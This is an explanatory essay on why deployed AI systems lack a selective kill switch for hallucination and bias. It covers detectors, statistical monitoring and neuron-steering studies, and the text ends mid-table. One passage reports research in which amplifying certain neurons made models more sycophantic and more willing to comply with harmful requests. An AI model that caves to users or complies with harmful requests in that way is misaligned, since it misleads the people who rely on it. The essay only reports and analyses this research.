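# Why there is no practical kill switch for bias and hallucination in deployed AI systems

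## What a kill switch does, and what it would have to do here

A kill switch is a mechanism, prepared in advance, that stops a system quickly and leaves it in a safe state. Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and elevators have one. Most hosted AI services, which run on the provider's computers and are reached over the internet, have one too, because the provider can cut off access, often within minutes. This full stop switches off a whole model, product or feature, so the good outputs are lost along with the bad. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days over fabrications (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*).

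Someone who runs a useful chatbot that sometimes invents things usually wants to stop the inventions and keep everything else running. Nobody has such a selective stop for hallucination or bias. O'Brien and colleagues list twenty restrictions that a developer can place on a model after release, which they call deployment corrections. Most of them limit the model by user, volume, feature or type of use, or shut it down completely. Output filtering does restrict content, but their examples are malware and viral genome sequences, which a program has some chance of recognising by their form. It can't catch a wrong refund deadline that way, because a correct one has the same form.

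### How an emergency stop works in a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Scram* defines a scram as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, either automatically or by the operator. The rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going.

An emergency reactor shutdown starts with a measured signal, such as temperature or pressure in the core, for which engineers have set a threshold in advance. The US rules for reactors, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* in the Code of Federal Regulations, require a protection system that senses accident conditions and starts the shutdown automatically, so that the fuel stays within its design limits. In pressurised water reactors, the control rods are usually fully inserted within two to four seconds, according to the engineering reference page *SCRAM*.

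Getting a reactor to a safe state takes more work than stopping it. Under the same rules, the protection system must fail into a safe state if it loses power or connection, no single failure may disable it, and operators must be able to test it while the reactor runs. Even after a perfect scram, the fuel keeps giving off heat once the chain reaction has ended, so the rules also require a separate system to remove that heat. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the rods went in as designed, but part of the core later melted because the cooling failed.

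A scram is meant to shut a reactor down completely, so it shows only how a full stop works. Stock exchanges have something closer to a selective stop. The US investor-information page *stock market circuit breakers* describes market-wide halts, which stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day (before 3:25 p.m.) and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. It also describes a five-minute pause for a single stock, which applies if the stock's price reaches the edge of a set band around its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. Trading in every other stock continues. This works because each trade is labelled with its stock, so the exchange doesn't have to work out which trades to stop.

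### The two faults

A hallucination is a fluent output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. A common example is an invented reference. A student asks a chatbot for five papers on a subject and gets four real ones and one that does not exist, with plausible authors, journal and year. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten language models that included members of the GPT-5 family, found that the mean rate of citation hallucination was 41.3% for models that anyone can download and 42.3% for the rest. Even people who know the problem well run into it. An article on hallucination in the computing magazine ACM Queue contains a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up, left in place with a note saying that it was invented.

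Citing is a hard task for these models, and a 42% rate there does not carry over to other work. ACM Queue's figures, from about 2024, range from 2% for some models on short summaries to 50% in areas such as law and healthcare. The errors also differ in kind. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) uses Ji and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts a source that someone can check, and extrinsic hallucination, which supplies claims found in no source the model learned from. A checker with the source document has a fair chance of catching the first kind, but has no such document for the second and would have to check the answer against the world at large.

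Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, without a justification in the task. Suppose a tool ranks applicants for a warehouse job. Two equally qualified groups of 1,000 people apply, and the tool shortlists 300 from the first and 270 from the second. Thirty people in the second group have lost an interview, but nobody can identify them because each rejected applicant's rank looks ordinary.

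Both halves of the definition matter. A tool that misjudges everyone at random is bad but not biased. Ranking down applicants without a driving licence may be justified if the job is driving a van, even if fewer people in one group hold a licence, but it probably isn't if the job is packing boxes. Judging whether an output is biased therefore requires information about the job that the output doesn't contain.

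### The layers of a deployed system

The system a customer thinks of as "the AI" has several parts, and different people control them. For example, a customer might ask an online shop's help chatbot whether she can return opened headphones after 40 days.

The weights are at the bottom. They are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. A model usually has billions of them, and the shop typically rents access to them from a developer. The developer can retrain the model, or change a small part of the weights to correct a particular fact or behaviour (weight editing). It can also leave the weights alone and, while the model runs, change its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes (steering). Training can also encourage abstention, where the model declines to answer, for instance by saying that it does not know.

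The next layer after the weights is the standing instructions, which the shop places before every conversation, such as "be polite" and "talk only about our products". Then come the retrieved documents, such as the shop's returns policy, which the software looks up and gives to the model with the customer's question. Filters check the question, the answer or both, and block anything that matches a rule or is flagged by a classifier. The application around these layers is ordinary software that displays the answer, stores it and perhaps issues the refund. The last layer is people, such as the customer who posts the parcel and the clerk who decides whether to honour the chatbot's promise.

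A false answer can start in almost any of these layers. If the shop's files contain last year's policy page, the chatbot will repeat last year's terms until someone replaces the page. If the standing instructions forbid the chatbot to answer "I don't know", someone can rewrite them in a minute. But the model may also blend the shop's terms with the thousands of other returns policies in its training data, and then the answer will be wrong even if every other layer is working correctly.

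*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weaknesses behind prominent AI failures often extend well beyond the model, into data pipelines, system integration, daily operation and human oversight. The study collected 9,705 media articles on AI incidents, but this claim is part of its framing and does not come from a count of those articles. The claim does fit the shop's situation. Anyone trying to use a kill switch would first have to know which layer the fault is in, and that layer may belong to another company.

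### Localised and distributed failure

The stale policy page is a localised failure, meaning one with a single identifiable cause that someone can disable by itself. Software engineers have good tools for such failures, including rollback, which returns a service to an earlier version of the model or its settings, and small switches built for a single function. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, quotes Google's report on its June 2025 cloud outage, in which the company describes a "red-button" it had shipped with a new feature to turn off only that code path.

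An outage at Cloudflare (2025), whose network sits between websites and their visitors, shows how a localised failure unfolds. On December 5, 2025, at 08:47, engineers sent out a configuration change that reached the whole network within a minute. Servers began returning an error code instead of pages, which affected sites behind about 28% of the company's web traffic. Automated alerts went off at 08:50. The engineers traced the errors to the change, reversed it at 09:11, and had all traffic back by 09:12.

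Nearly everything about that fault made it easy to stop. Failed requests carry an error code. The trouble began right after the engineers' own change, they had a good earlier state to restore, and they sent the fix through the same channel as the faulty change.

The change in question was made with a kill switch. Cloudflare has a "killswitch" system that disables a single misbehaving rule, and the engineers used it to turn off some test rules that customers did not need. They had never applied it to a rule of that type. The system skipped the rule correctly, but a later line of code crashed when it tried to use the result that the rule would have produced. The bug had existed for years. A selective stop, where one exists, is therefore another mechanism that can break, which is presumably why the reactor rules require testing.

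A distributed failure arises from many parts of a model and appears across many outputs, so there is no single part to disable. For example, a chatbot might get 2% of its answers wrong, on no particular subject. The false answers have no error code to mark them and weren't caused by a recent change. The previous version also gave false answers, perhaps more of them.

The way a language model produces text explains much of this. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, and the application usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An ACM Queue article gives the example of a model that recalls a fact in 99% of such draws. Without the randomness, the model may still recall the fact for only 99% of the reasonable ways to ask. The right and wrong answers come from the same weights by the same procedure, so there is no faulty line of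 code to delete. The article concludes that no simple "fix" exists.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week. If each asked one question a week and 2% of the answers were false, the systems would give 14 million false answers a week. Shutting the systems down would stop those, along with the 686 million answers that were fine.

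The warehouse tool is distributed in a second sense. With the chatbot, a patient person with a library could at least take one answer and establish that it was false. The tool's fault consists in ranking one group slightly lower everywhere, so it exists only in the comparison between groups, and a close look at any one ranking may turn up nothing. (A biased tool can have a localised fault too. If a programmer wrote in a deduction for gaps in employment, and the deduction causes the difference, another programmer can take it out.)

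### What the switch would need

Comparing hallucination and bias with the reactor and the Cloudflare outage shows what a kill switch for either fault would have to do.

1. Notice the fault. A scram begins with a number that crosses a line. The switch needs a signal that rises when false answers or unequal treatment rise, and a threshold that somebody has chosen beforehand.

2. Separate faulty output from good. Without this step the only stop available is the full one. Exchanges get the separation for nothing, from the name of the stock. Here something has to tell the false answer from the true one, or find the thirty applicants.

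3. Act fast enough, which depends on how soon the output has its effect. Customers read a chatbot's answer as it appears, so the stop has to come within seconds or before the answer goes out. A recruiter may not open the warehouse ranking until two days later.

4. Reach every copy. One model may serve thousands of applications that other companies have built on it. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, goes further still. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* prizes such models for research because their weights stay fixed, so that others can repeat a test on the identical model. By the same token, a correction made by the developer does not change the copies already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there.

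5. Leave a workable fallback, meaning whatever does the work while the AI system is off: staff, a simpler program or an earlier model. This is the counterpart of the reactor's cooling. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break the applications built on it and, in certain industries, cost lives. They want developers to arrange fallbacks with their customers in advance.

6. Allow past decisions to be reopened. If the warehouse switches its tool off on Friday, the people it rejected on Monday stay rejected. To put that right, someone needs a record of what went into the tool, what came out, which version was running and who acted on the result.

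7. Give someone the authority to use it. In a reactor the protection system or the operator can order the scram, and neither has to call a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues ask AI developers to settle in advance who decides, with automatic triggers where a failure moves quickly and human ones where the case needs thought or the monitoring has missed something. The shop in the example may have no say over the weights, while the developer may never see the returns policy. A regulator may have a claim as well, and legislation such as the AI Kill Switch Act belongs under this heading.

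## Detecting a fault that shows only in rates

Cloudflare's alerts went off within minutes because failed requests carry an error code, and most online services have similar alarms for crashes and slow replies. But if the shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her headphones when the limit is 30, no alarm goes off, because the reply arrives on time with the code for success. The warehouse tool also triggers no alarm when it ranks one group of applicants slightly too low, because the software is running as usual.

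A kill switch for hallucination or bias therefore needs a different trigger. Software could flag a single output as probably false and hold it back, or someone could track the share of false or unfair outputs and act when it rises. Most research on detecting hallucination has gone into flagging single outputs, which a selective stop would need. Bias can be detected only from the rate of unfair outputs.

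### Asking the same question ten times

The best-known way to flag a single answer is semantic entropy. Asked the same question repeatedly, a model with no firm answer tends to give different ones, and the method relies on this. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the cancer drug sotorasib. The same model sometimes names the right target, a mutation called KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

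1. Sample. Software puts the same question to the model several times (ten in their main experiments), with enough randomness for the answers to vary.

2. Group by meaning. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" go together.

3. Measure the spread. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all groups. Ten answers that agree score 0. Six answers of G12C and four of G12D score 0.67, and ten different answers score 2.30. Software then flags any question that scores above a chosen threshold.

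This is the simpler version, which only counts answers. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, and performs about the same. Either version can group answers incorrectly. When the researchers asked a model for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

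Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.691 for a measure based on wording rather than meaning.

Those models dated from 2023, such as Llama 2, and semantic entropy has done worse in later tests. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the model. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 on a different benchmark. Li and colleagues drew five answers per question instead of ten, which may explain part of the drop, but drawing more takes more computation. Even with five, the service has to generate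 several extra answers and compare them all before releasing one.

### Reading the model while it writes

A cheaper method looks inside the model. As a language model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that someone has trained on these numbers. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra computing, so it can flag an invented name as the name appears. (Some researchers go further and look for individual neurons linked to hallucination, in order to suppress them. A linear probe changes nothing in the model.)

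Getting training examples is the hard part because someone has to mark which words in a long answer are false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues automated this marking in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They had several models write long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and references. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out entities such as names, dates and citations, and labelled each as supported or not. The researchers trained their probes to predict those labels from activations near the model's last layer. They also built a stronger version that adds small trainable parts to the model. These parts can change what the model writes, but an extra penalty during training kept the change small.

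On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scored 0.87 and the stronger version 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, the stronger version caught 72% of invented ones. It caught 71% on medical questions that it had not seen in training and 95% on short trivia answers. This is good progress, but Obeso and colleagues call the reliability on long text insufficient for production.

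The labels may be wrong too, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes are probably labelling errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them, but it also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities.

A probe for entities can also miss false claims about how real entities are related, and better labels won't fix this. If a model writes that Marie Curie won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, the person and the prize are both real, but she didn't win it. Obeso and colleagues list such relational errors as a limitation. Their method also doesn't target answers that contradict a document the model was given, which is the error that matters most to the shop with the returns policy.

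Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a separate model to detect errors of reasoning by scoring every token of a finished text. They measured it by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, and runs from 0 to 100. On flawed solutions to maths problems, their largest detector scored between 64 and 69, much better than the 46 to 49 the same model scored before the training. But it still leaves many faulty steps unmarked or marks sound ones, even in maths, where errors are comparatively easy to define.

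Hallucination detectors' scores vary widely with the test. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports at least 0.997 for its probes on one standard set of questions, HaluEval-QA, and 0.904 to 0.925 on a harder one, TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues tested similar probes across eight question-answering sets, and the best on each model averaged only 0.78 to 0.82. No type of detector was best on every test. The best probe reached 0.93 on tool use, where the model must call another program correctly, but on summaries no detector reached 0.70 with any of the four models in the main comparison.

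I would put more weight on the lower figures.

The near-perfect scores come from the model's best layer on each set of questions, but a live service gets questions of every kind. A probe can also learn the quirks of a benchmark. *Grounding Probes* (2026) acknowledges this risk. It trained its probes on one part of a benchmark and tested them on another, but both parts use the same labelling convention, so a good score can't show whether a probe tracks the truth or the convention.

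A live service must also pick one threshold and keep to it, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), the detector with the best AUROC did much worse on one of the two models with a fixed threshold, because the threshold did not carry over from one dataset to another. Another detector caught no hallucinated tokens on a set of questions about current events.

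Another obstacle is that the shop rents its model, so it normally can't see the activations, and only the developer could run a probe on them. The shop could instead use the method in *Grounding Probes*, which passes the finished text through a second, open model and probes that model.

### Errors that a model repeats

If the shop's policy page is out of date, the chatbot will give the same wrong terms ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy will be zero. The same happens when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover answers that are consistently wrong.

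*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is close to chance and sometimes below it. The score can fall below chance because right answers vary a little, so a wrong answer that never varies looks safer than a correct one.

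Probes lose less on self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on others. Adding a probe on a second model raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This works because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But a second model doesn't help with the stale policy page if it receives the same page.

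Across nine models of different sizes, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A larger model's errors are therefore more often the kind that is hard to catch. The frequency of self-consistent errors also depends on the model and the task. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations on one dataset were identical in all ten samples.

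Something similar may happen within a single long answer, because a false statement becomes part of the text the model continues from, and more false statements can follow smoothly from it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These follow-on claims were also almost four times as numerous as the first ones. The result needs confirming because it comes from a single-author preprint and the comparison covers only small models.

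### A million answers a day

Even a detector that does well in tests can produce mostly false alarms in use, because most answers are true. If a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a day and 2% are false, a detector that catches 90% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones will flag 18,000 false answers and 49,000 true ones each day. Those detection rates are better than Obeso and colleagues achieved on long text.

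| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| True answers | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |

The detector raises 67,000 alarms a day, and 18,000 of them, or about 27%, are correct. If the service withheld every flagged answer, it would block 18,000 false answers and 49,000 true ones, and another 2,000 false answers would still get through. For at least half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8% of the true answers.

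Tests hide this because they usually contain a far higher share of wrong answers than a live service does. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simple detector on GPT-5 mini. It asks the model how confident it is and withholds the least confident answers. On a set of obscure factual questions, it withheld 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. More than half of the model's answers to these questions were wrong, so about 81% of the withheld answers were wrong. If only 2% of all answers were wrong and the detection rates stayed the same, about 7% of the withheld answers would be wrong.

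False flags become more likely as answers get longer. If a detector is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of genuine entities, and the flags fall independently, an answer with ten genuine names and dates has about a 65% chance of at least one false flag. A service could reasonably use such flags to underline doubtful words for the reader or to send an answer for a second check, but they are a poor basis for an automatic stop.

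### Watching the rate instead

A detector that is too unreliable to judge one answer can still help show that something has changed. Suppose a new version of the chatbot raises the share of false answers from 2% to 3%. The same detector would raise 75,500 alarms a day instead of 67,000. A count of that size varies by chance by only a few hundred from day to day, so the rise would stand out on the first day.

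A rise in the number of flagged answers is hard to interpret. If the detector began to flag 5.9% of true answers instead of 5%, the count would rise by about as much with no increase in false answers. This could easily happen if customers started asking about a new product, because thresholds carry over badly between datasets. To tell whether false answers have increased or the detector is flagging more true ones, someone has to check a random sample of answers against the facts.

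Using another AI model for that job adds the model's own errors to the count. The labelling system that Obeso and colleagues used found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of untouched entities. If 2% of a service's entities were false, a labeller with those error rates would flag about 17%. Almost all of the flagged entities would be correct, and a rise in false entities from 2% to 3% would increase the flagged share by less than one percentage point. People who know the shop's policies would do better, but they can check only a few hundred answers a day.

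### Why one decision can't prove bias

The warehouse tool's fault shows only when groups are compared, so an employer can't detect it from one applicant's rank. Running the same application twice with only the name changed would show whether the name affects the rank. But the rank may instead depend on a postcode or a gap in employment that is more common in one group, and then both runs would give the same result.

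The usual evidence is therefore a comparison of selection rates. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule, from the employee selection guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and treats a result below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure may be disadvantaging the group. The warehouse tool, with selection rates of 30% and 27%, has a ratio of 0.9 and passes.

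This rule of thumb does not account for chance. Suppose a tool gives every applicant in two groups the same 20% chance of being shortlisted, and 50 people from each group apply. By chance alone, the lower rate will fall below four fifths of the higher one more than half the time. With tens of thousands of applicants, a ratio of 0.9 can be firm evidence of a real difference, yet it would pass the rule.

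How many people does it take to tell a real difference from luck? A standard calculation starts from two choices. The first is how often a false alarm is acceptable when the groups' true rates are equal, usually 5%. The second is the power, the chance of noticing a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. For true rates of 20% and 16%, the number needed in each group is

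(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440.

An employer with 100 applicants a week from each group would wait more than 14 weeks for that many. The number needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks, and halving the gap roughly quadruples it. Detecting the warehouse tool's difference of 30% against 27% takes about 3,550 people in each group. Someone who saw only the counts for the 1,000 in the example could not rule out luck, because an even-handed tool would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

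A fault that affects a small group is even harder to detect. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, detecting a rate of 16% for the group against 20% for everyone else takes about 700 of its members, and so about 14,000 applicants in all. Many employers will never get that many applicants for one kind of job.

This assumes that the employer knows which group each applicant belongs to. Applicants often don't have to disclose this, and those who do may differ from those who don't. An employer can guess from names or addresses, but wrong guesses mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. If the groups are of equal size and 10% of each end up in the wrong one, true rates of 20% and 16% will appear as 19.6% and 16.4%. The number of applicants needed in each group to detect the gap then rises from 1,440 to about 2,260.

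Selection rates are available on the day of the decision, but they don't show whether the tool passes over capable people more often in one group than in another. To learn that, the employer needs to know how people turned out. It may take six months to learn whether a new worker is any good, and a lender may wait years to see whether a loan goes bad. The employer usually never finds out how the people the tool rejected would have done. Researchers also disagree about which rates a fair tool should equalise.

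### How long to wait before raising the alarm

Anyone who monitors a rate has to decide how large a rise should count as a fault. Suppose the company behind the chatbot checks 500 random answers a day. If 2% of answers are false, it will find 10 errors on an average day, but chance will make it 7 on some days and 14 on others. If the rate rises to 3%, the average rises to 15.

An alarm set at 17 or more errors would go off by chance about once every 39 days and would take about three days on average to catch the rise to 3%. Raising the threshold to 20 errors would reduce false alarms to about one every 320 days but increase the average delay to about eight days. At a million answers a day, a rise of one percentage point means 10,000 extra false answers daily, so the extra five days would add about 50,000 false answers. Checking more answers each day would reduce both false alarms and delay,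 but 500 daily checks at five minutes each already take about 42 hours of work a day.

The same choice arises with bias, but more slowly. An employer that tests a hiring tool's decisions for bias separately each week, at the 5% significance level, should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the tool treats everyone alike. The employer can demand stronger evidence or wait for more applicants, but if the tool is biased, it will keep rejecting people unfairly in the meantime.

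## Finding and suppressing hallucination inside the model

Monitoring would matter much less if false answers came from one part of the model. The developer could turn that part off and leave the rest running, as Cloudflare's engineers do with a faulty rule. Researchers have found small groups of components whose activity correlates with false answers. So far, turning them off has done little to stop the false answers, and in one test it made the model slightly less accurate.

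### What a neuron does

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Some of these additions come from neurons, which sit in a part of the layer called the feed-forward network. Each neuron computes one number from the list, called its activation, then multiplies its own fixed pattern of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the list. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in all.

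Anyone who runs the model can easily turn a neuron off by multiplying its activation by zero. In this form of steering, multiplying by 0.5 weakens the neuron, and multiplying by 3 strengthens it.

But a neuron rarely represents only one feature. A feature can be any property that helps to predict the next word, such as "this is a surname" or "the text is about medicine". Models seem to represent many more features than they have neurons. They store each feature as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron is part of many patterns. Researchers call this superposition.

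Suppose a model has two neurons and three features to store. It can give feature A the activations (1, 0), feature B (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature's strength, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. When only B is present, the reading is 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, which the later layer can treat as absent. Turning off the first neuron removes A, but it also lowers the reading for B or C, when either is present alone, from 1 to 0.75. In a real layer, the overlaps between features are smaller but far more numerous.

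### Neurons that go with false answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known search for a source of hallucination. The researchers asked six open-weight models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. The wrong answers were therefore the repeated kind that semantic entropy tends to miss. The researchers then used GPT-4o to mark the words that gave the answer, such as a name, so that filler like "The answer is" would not affect the comparison.

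The researchers measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote those words by dividing the size of what the neuron added by the size of what all the neurons in its layer added together. This ratio accounts for the fact that a neuron with a high activation can still matter little if its pattern is weak.

They then fitted a sparse logistic regression, a linear probe with one weight for each neuron's contribution. It is sparse because the fitting procedure penalizes the weights in proportion to their total size, which pushes nearly all of them to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons.

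Only 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons were H-neurons, depending on the model, which is about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. On new trivia questions, with equal numbers of true and false answers, the H-neurons alone classified 70% to 84% correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, H-neurons scored 72% to 97% in five of the models but 43% in the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

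So far this is only another detector. To test whether the neurons affect the model's behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often a model accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed a false statement in a text it had to use, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. All four rates generally rose with the factor, though not always smoothly, and the larger models changed less. The researchers conclude that these neurons carry a general tendency to go along with the user, and that making up an answer is one example of it.

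None of the four tests measures how often a model gives a false answer to an ordinary question, which is what a kill switch would have to change. In the second test, turning the neurons down made models less likely to follow the text they were given. That helps when the text is false, but the shop with the returns policy wants its chatbot to follow the policy page even if the page contradicts what the model learned in training. The test used only false texts, so it can't show whether the models also began to ignore true ones.

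Gao and colleagues write that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough, and that the hard part is reducing hallucination while keeping the model useful. They also found that the neurons already predict false answers in the base model, before a developer trains it to chat, and that the later training barely changes them. They link this to the theory that some false answers are an unavoidable result of learning to predict text.

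### Turning the neurons off

Two later studies measured what happens to ordinary answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, using three sets of factual questions: trivia, biomedical questions and questions people had typed into a search engine. Detection still worked, but unevenly. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for search engine questions, with only four to nine neurons in each case.

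Cavus and colleagues also confirmed that the neurons have a causal effect, but turning them off made the models less accurate, the opposite of what a kill switch should do. When they turned off nine neurons in Gemma, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Turning off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so much of the drop may come from turning off any neurons at all. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%.

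Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the model answering "I don't know" more often rather than giving more false answers, because the marking scheme counts a refusal as wrong. But the model clearly did not get more questions right, and these figures do not show that hallucination was found and removed.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found no measurable effect from turning off H-neurons or tripling their activations. When they turned the neurons off in three models and compared the answers to 200 questions in each of six fields, the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance. The study uses "hallucination" loosely, since it includes mistakes in judging the mood of a financial headline or spotting a flaw in computer code. Still, both studies point to a very small effect on the answers.

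The way the regression selects neurons probably explains much of this. If two neurons always rise and fall together, one is enough for the prediction, and which one the regression selects is close to arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons they had selected on Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron they had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave a partly different set each time. With a penalty that spreads the weight over related neurons instead of picking one, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked at the top.

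The selected neurons are therefore better understood as representatives of larger groups. One neuron is enough to detect what its group is doing, but turning it off is a poor way to suppress the group because the other neurons keep working. Vaddi and Vaddi similarly suggest that the tendency to hallucinate is spread redundantly over many neurons.

The groups also differ by type of question. On Gemma, the trivia and biomedical questions shared four selected neurons, the trivia and web questions shared one, and the biomedical and web questions shared none. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for both trivia and biomedical questions, and again in MedGemma, so it would be a good candidate for closer study. Cavus and colleagues did not test the effect of turning off that neuron alone.

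Turning off a much larger group of neurons would risk suppressing some that help the model elsewhere. Cavus and colleagues' detectors carried over fairly well between the three question sets, which suggests some common signal behind the different neurons, but all three sets ask for facts. Vaddi and Vaddi compared fields as different as case law, school science, moral judgement and computer code, and found that the average AUROC fell from 0.78 within a field to 0.56 across fields. In one model, a detector trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so the neurons that had marked wrong answers in code tended to mark right answers there. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether turning off even their small sets of neurons affected the model's other abilities.

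### Steering the choice between answering and declining

A different approach is to study the step before the false fact, where the model either starts to answer or abstains. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions had no available answer. Some were about things nobody knows, and others came with a passage that did not contain the answer or were missing one necessary document.

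Their measure uses the scores that a model gives to every possible first token of its reply. (The model converts these scores into probabilities before it picks a token.) The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated all other tokens as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is then

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any declining token.

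They count the model as committing to an answer if the margin is zero or more, and as abstaining if it is negative. Raising *e* to the power of the margin gives the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. For one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so its most likely first token for an answer was about 26 times as probable as its most likely first token for a refusal.

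Although the measure uses only one token, it matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as an answer and changed course halfway.

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues put adjustable gates on the outputs of feed-forward blocks, each containing all the neurons of one layer, and attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with a pressure pushing every gate open and once with a pressure pushing every gate shut. They classified components that stayed shut despite the first pressure as abstention-promoting, and those that stayed open despite the second as commitment-promoting. Together, these made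 up 2% to 12% of a model's components.

The researchers then steered the models by multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model still began to answer.

| Model | Normal strength | 3 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 37.9% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
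| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 33.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
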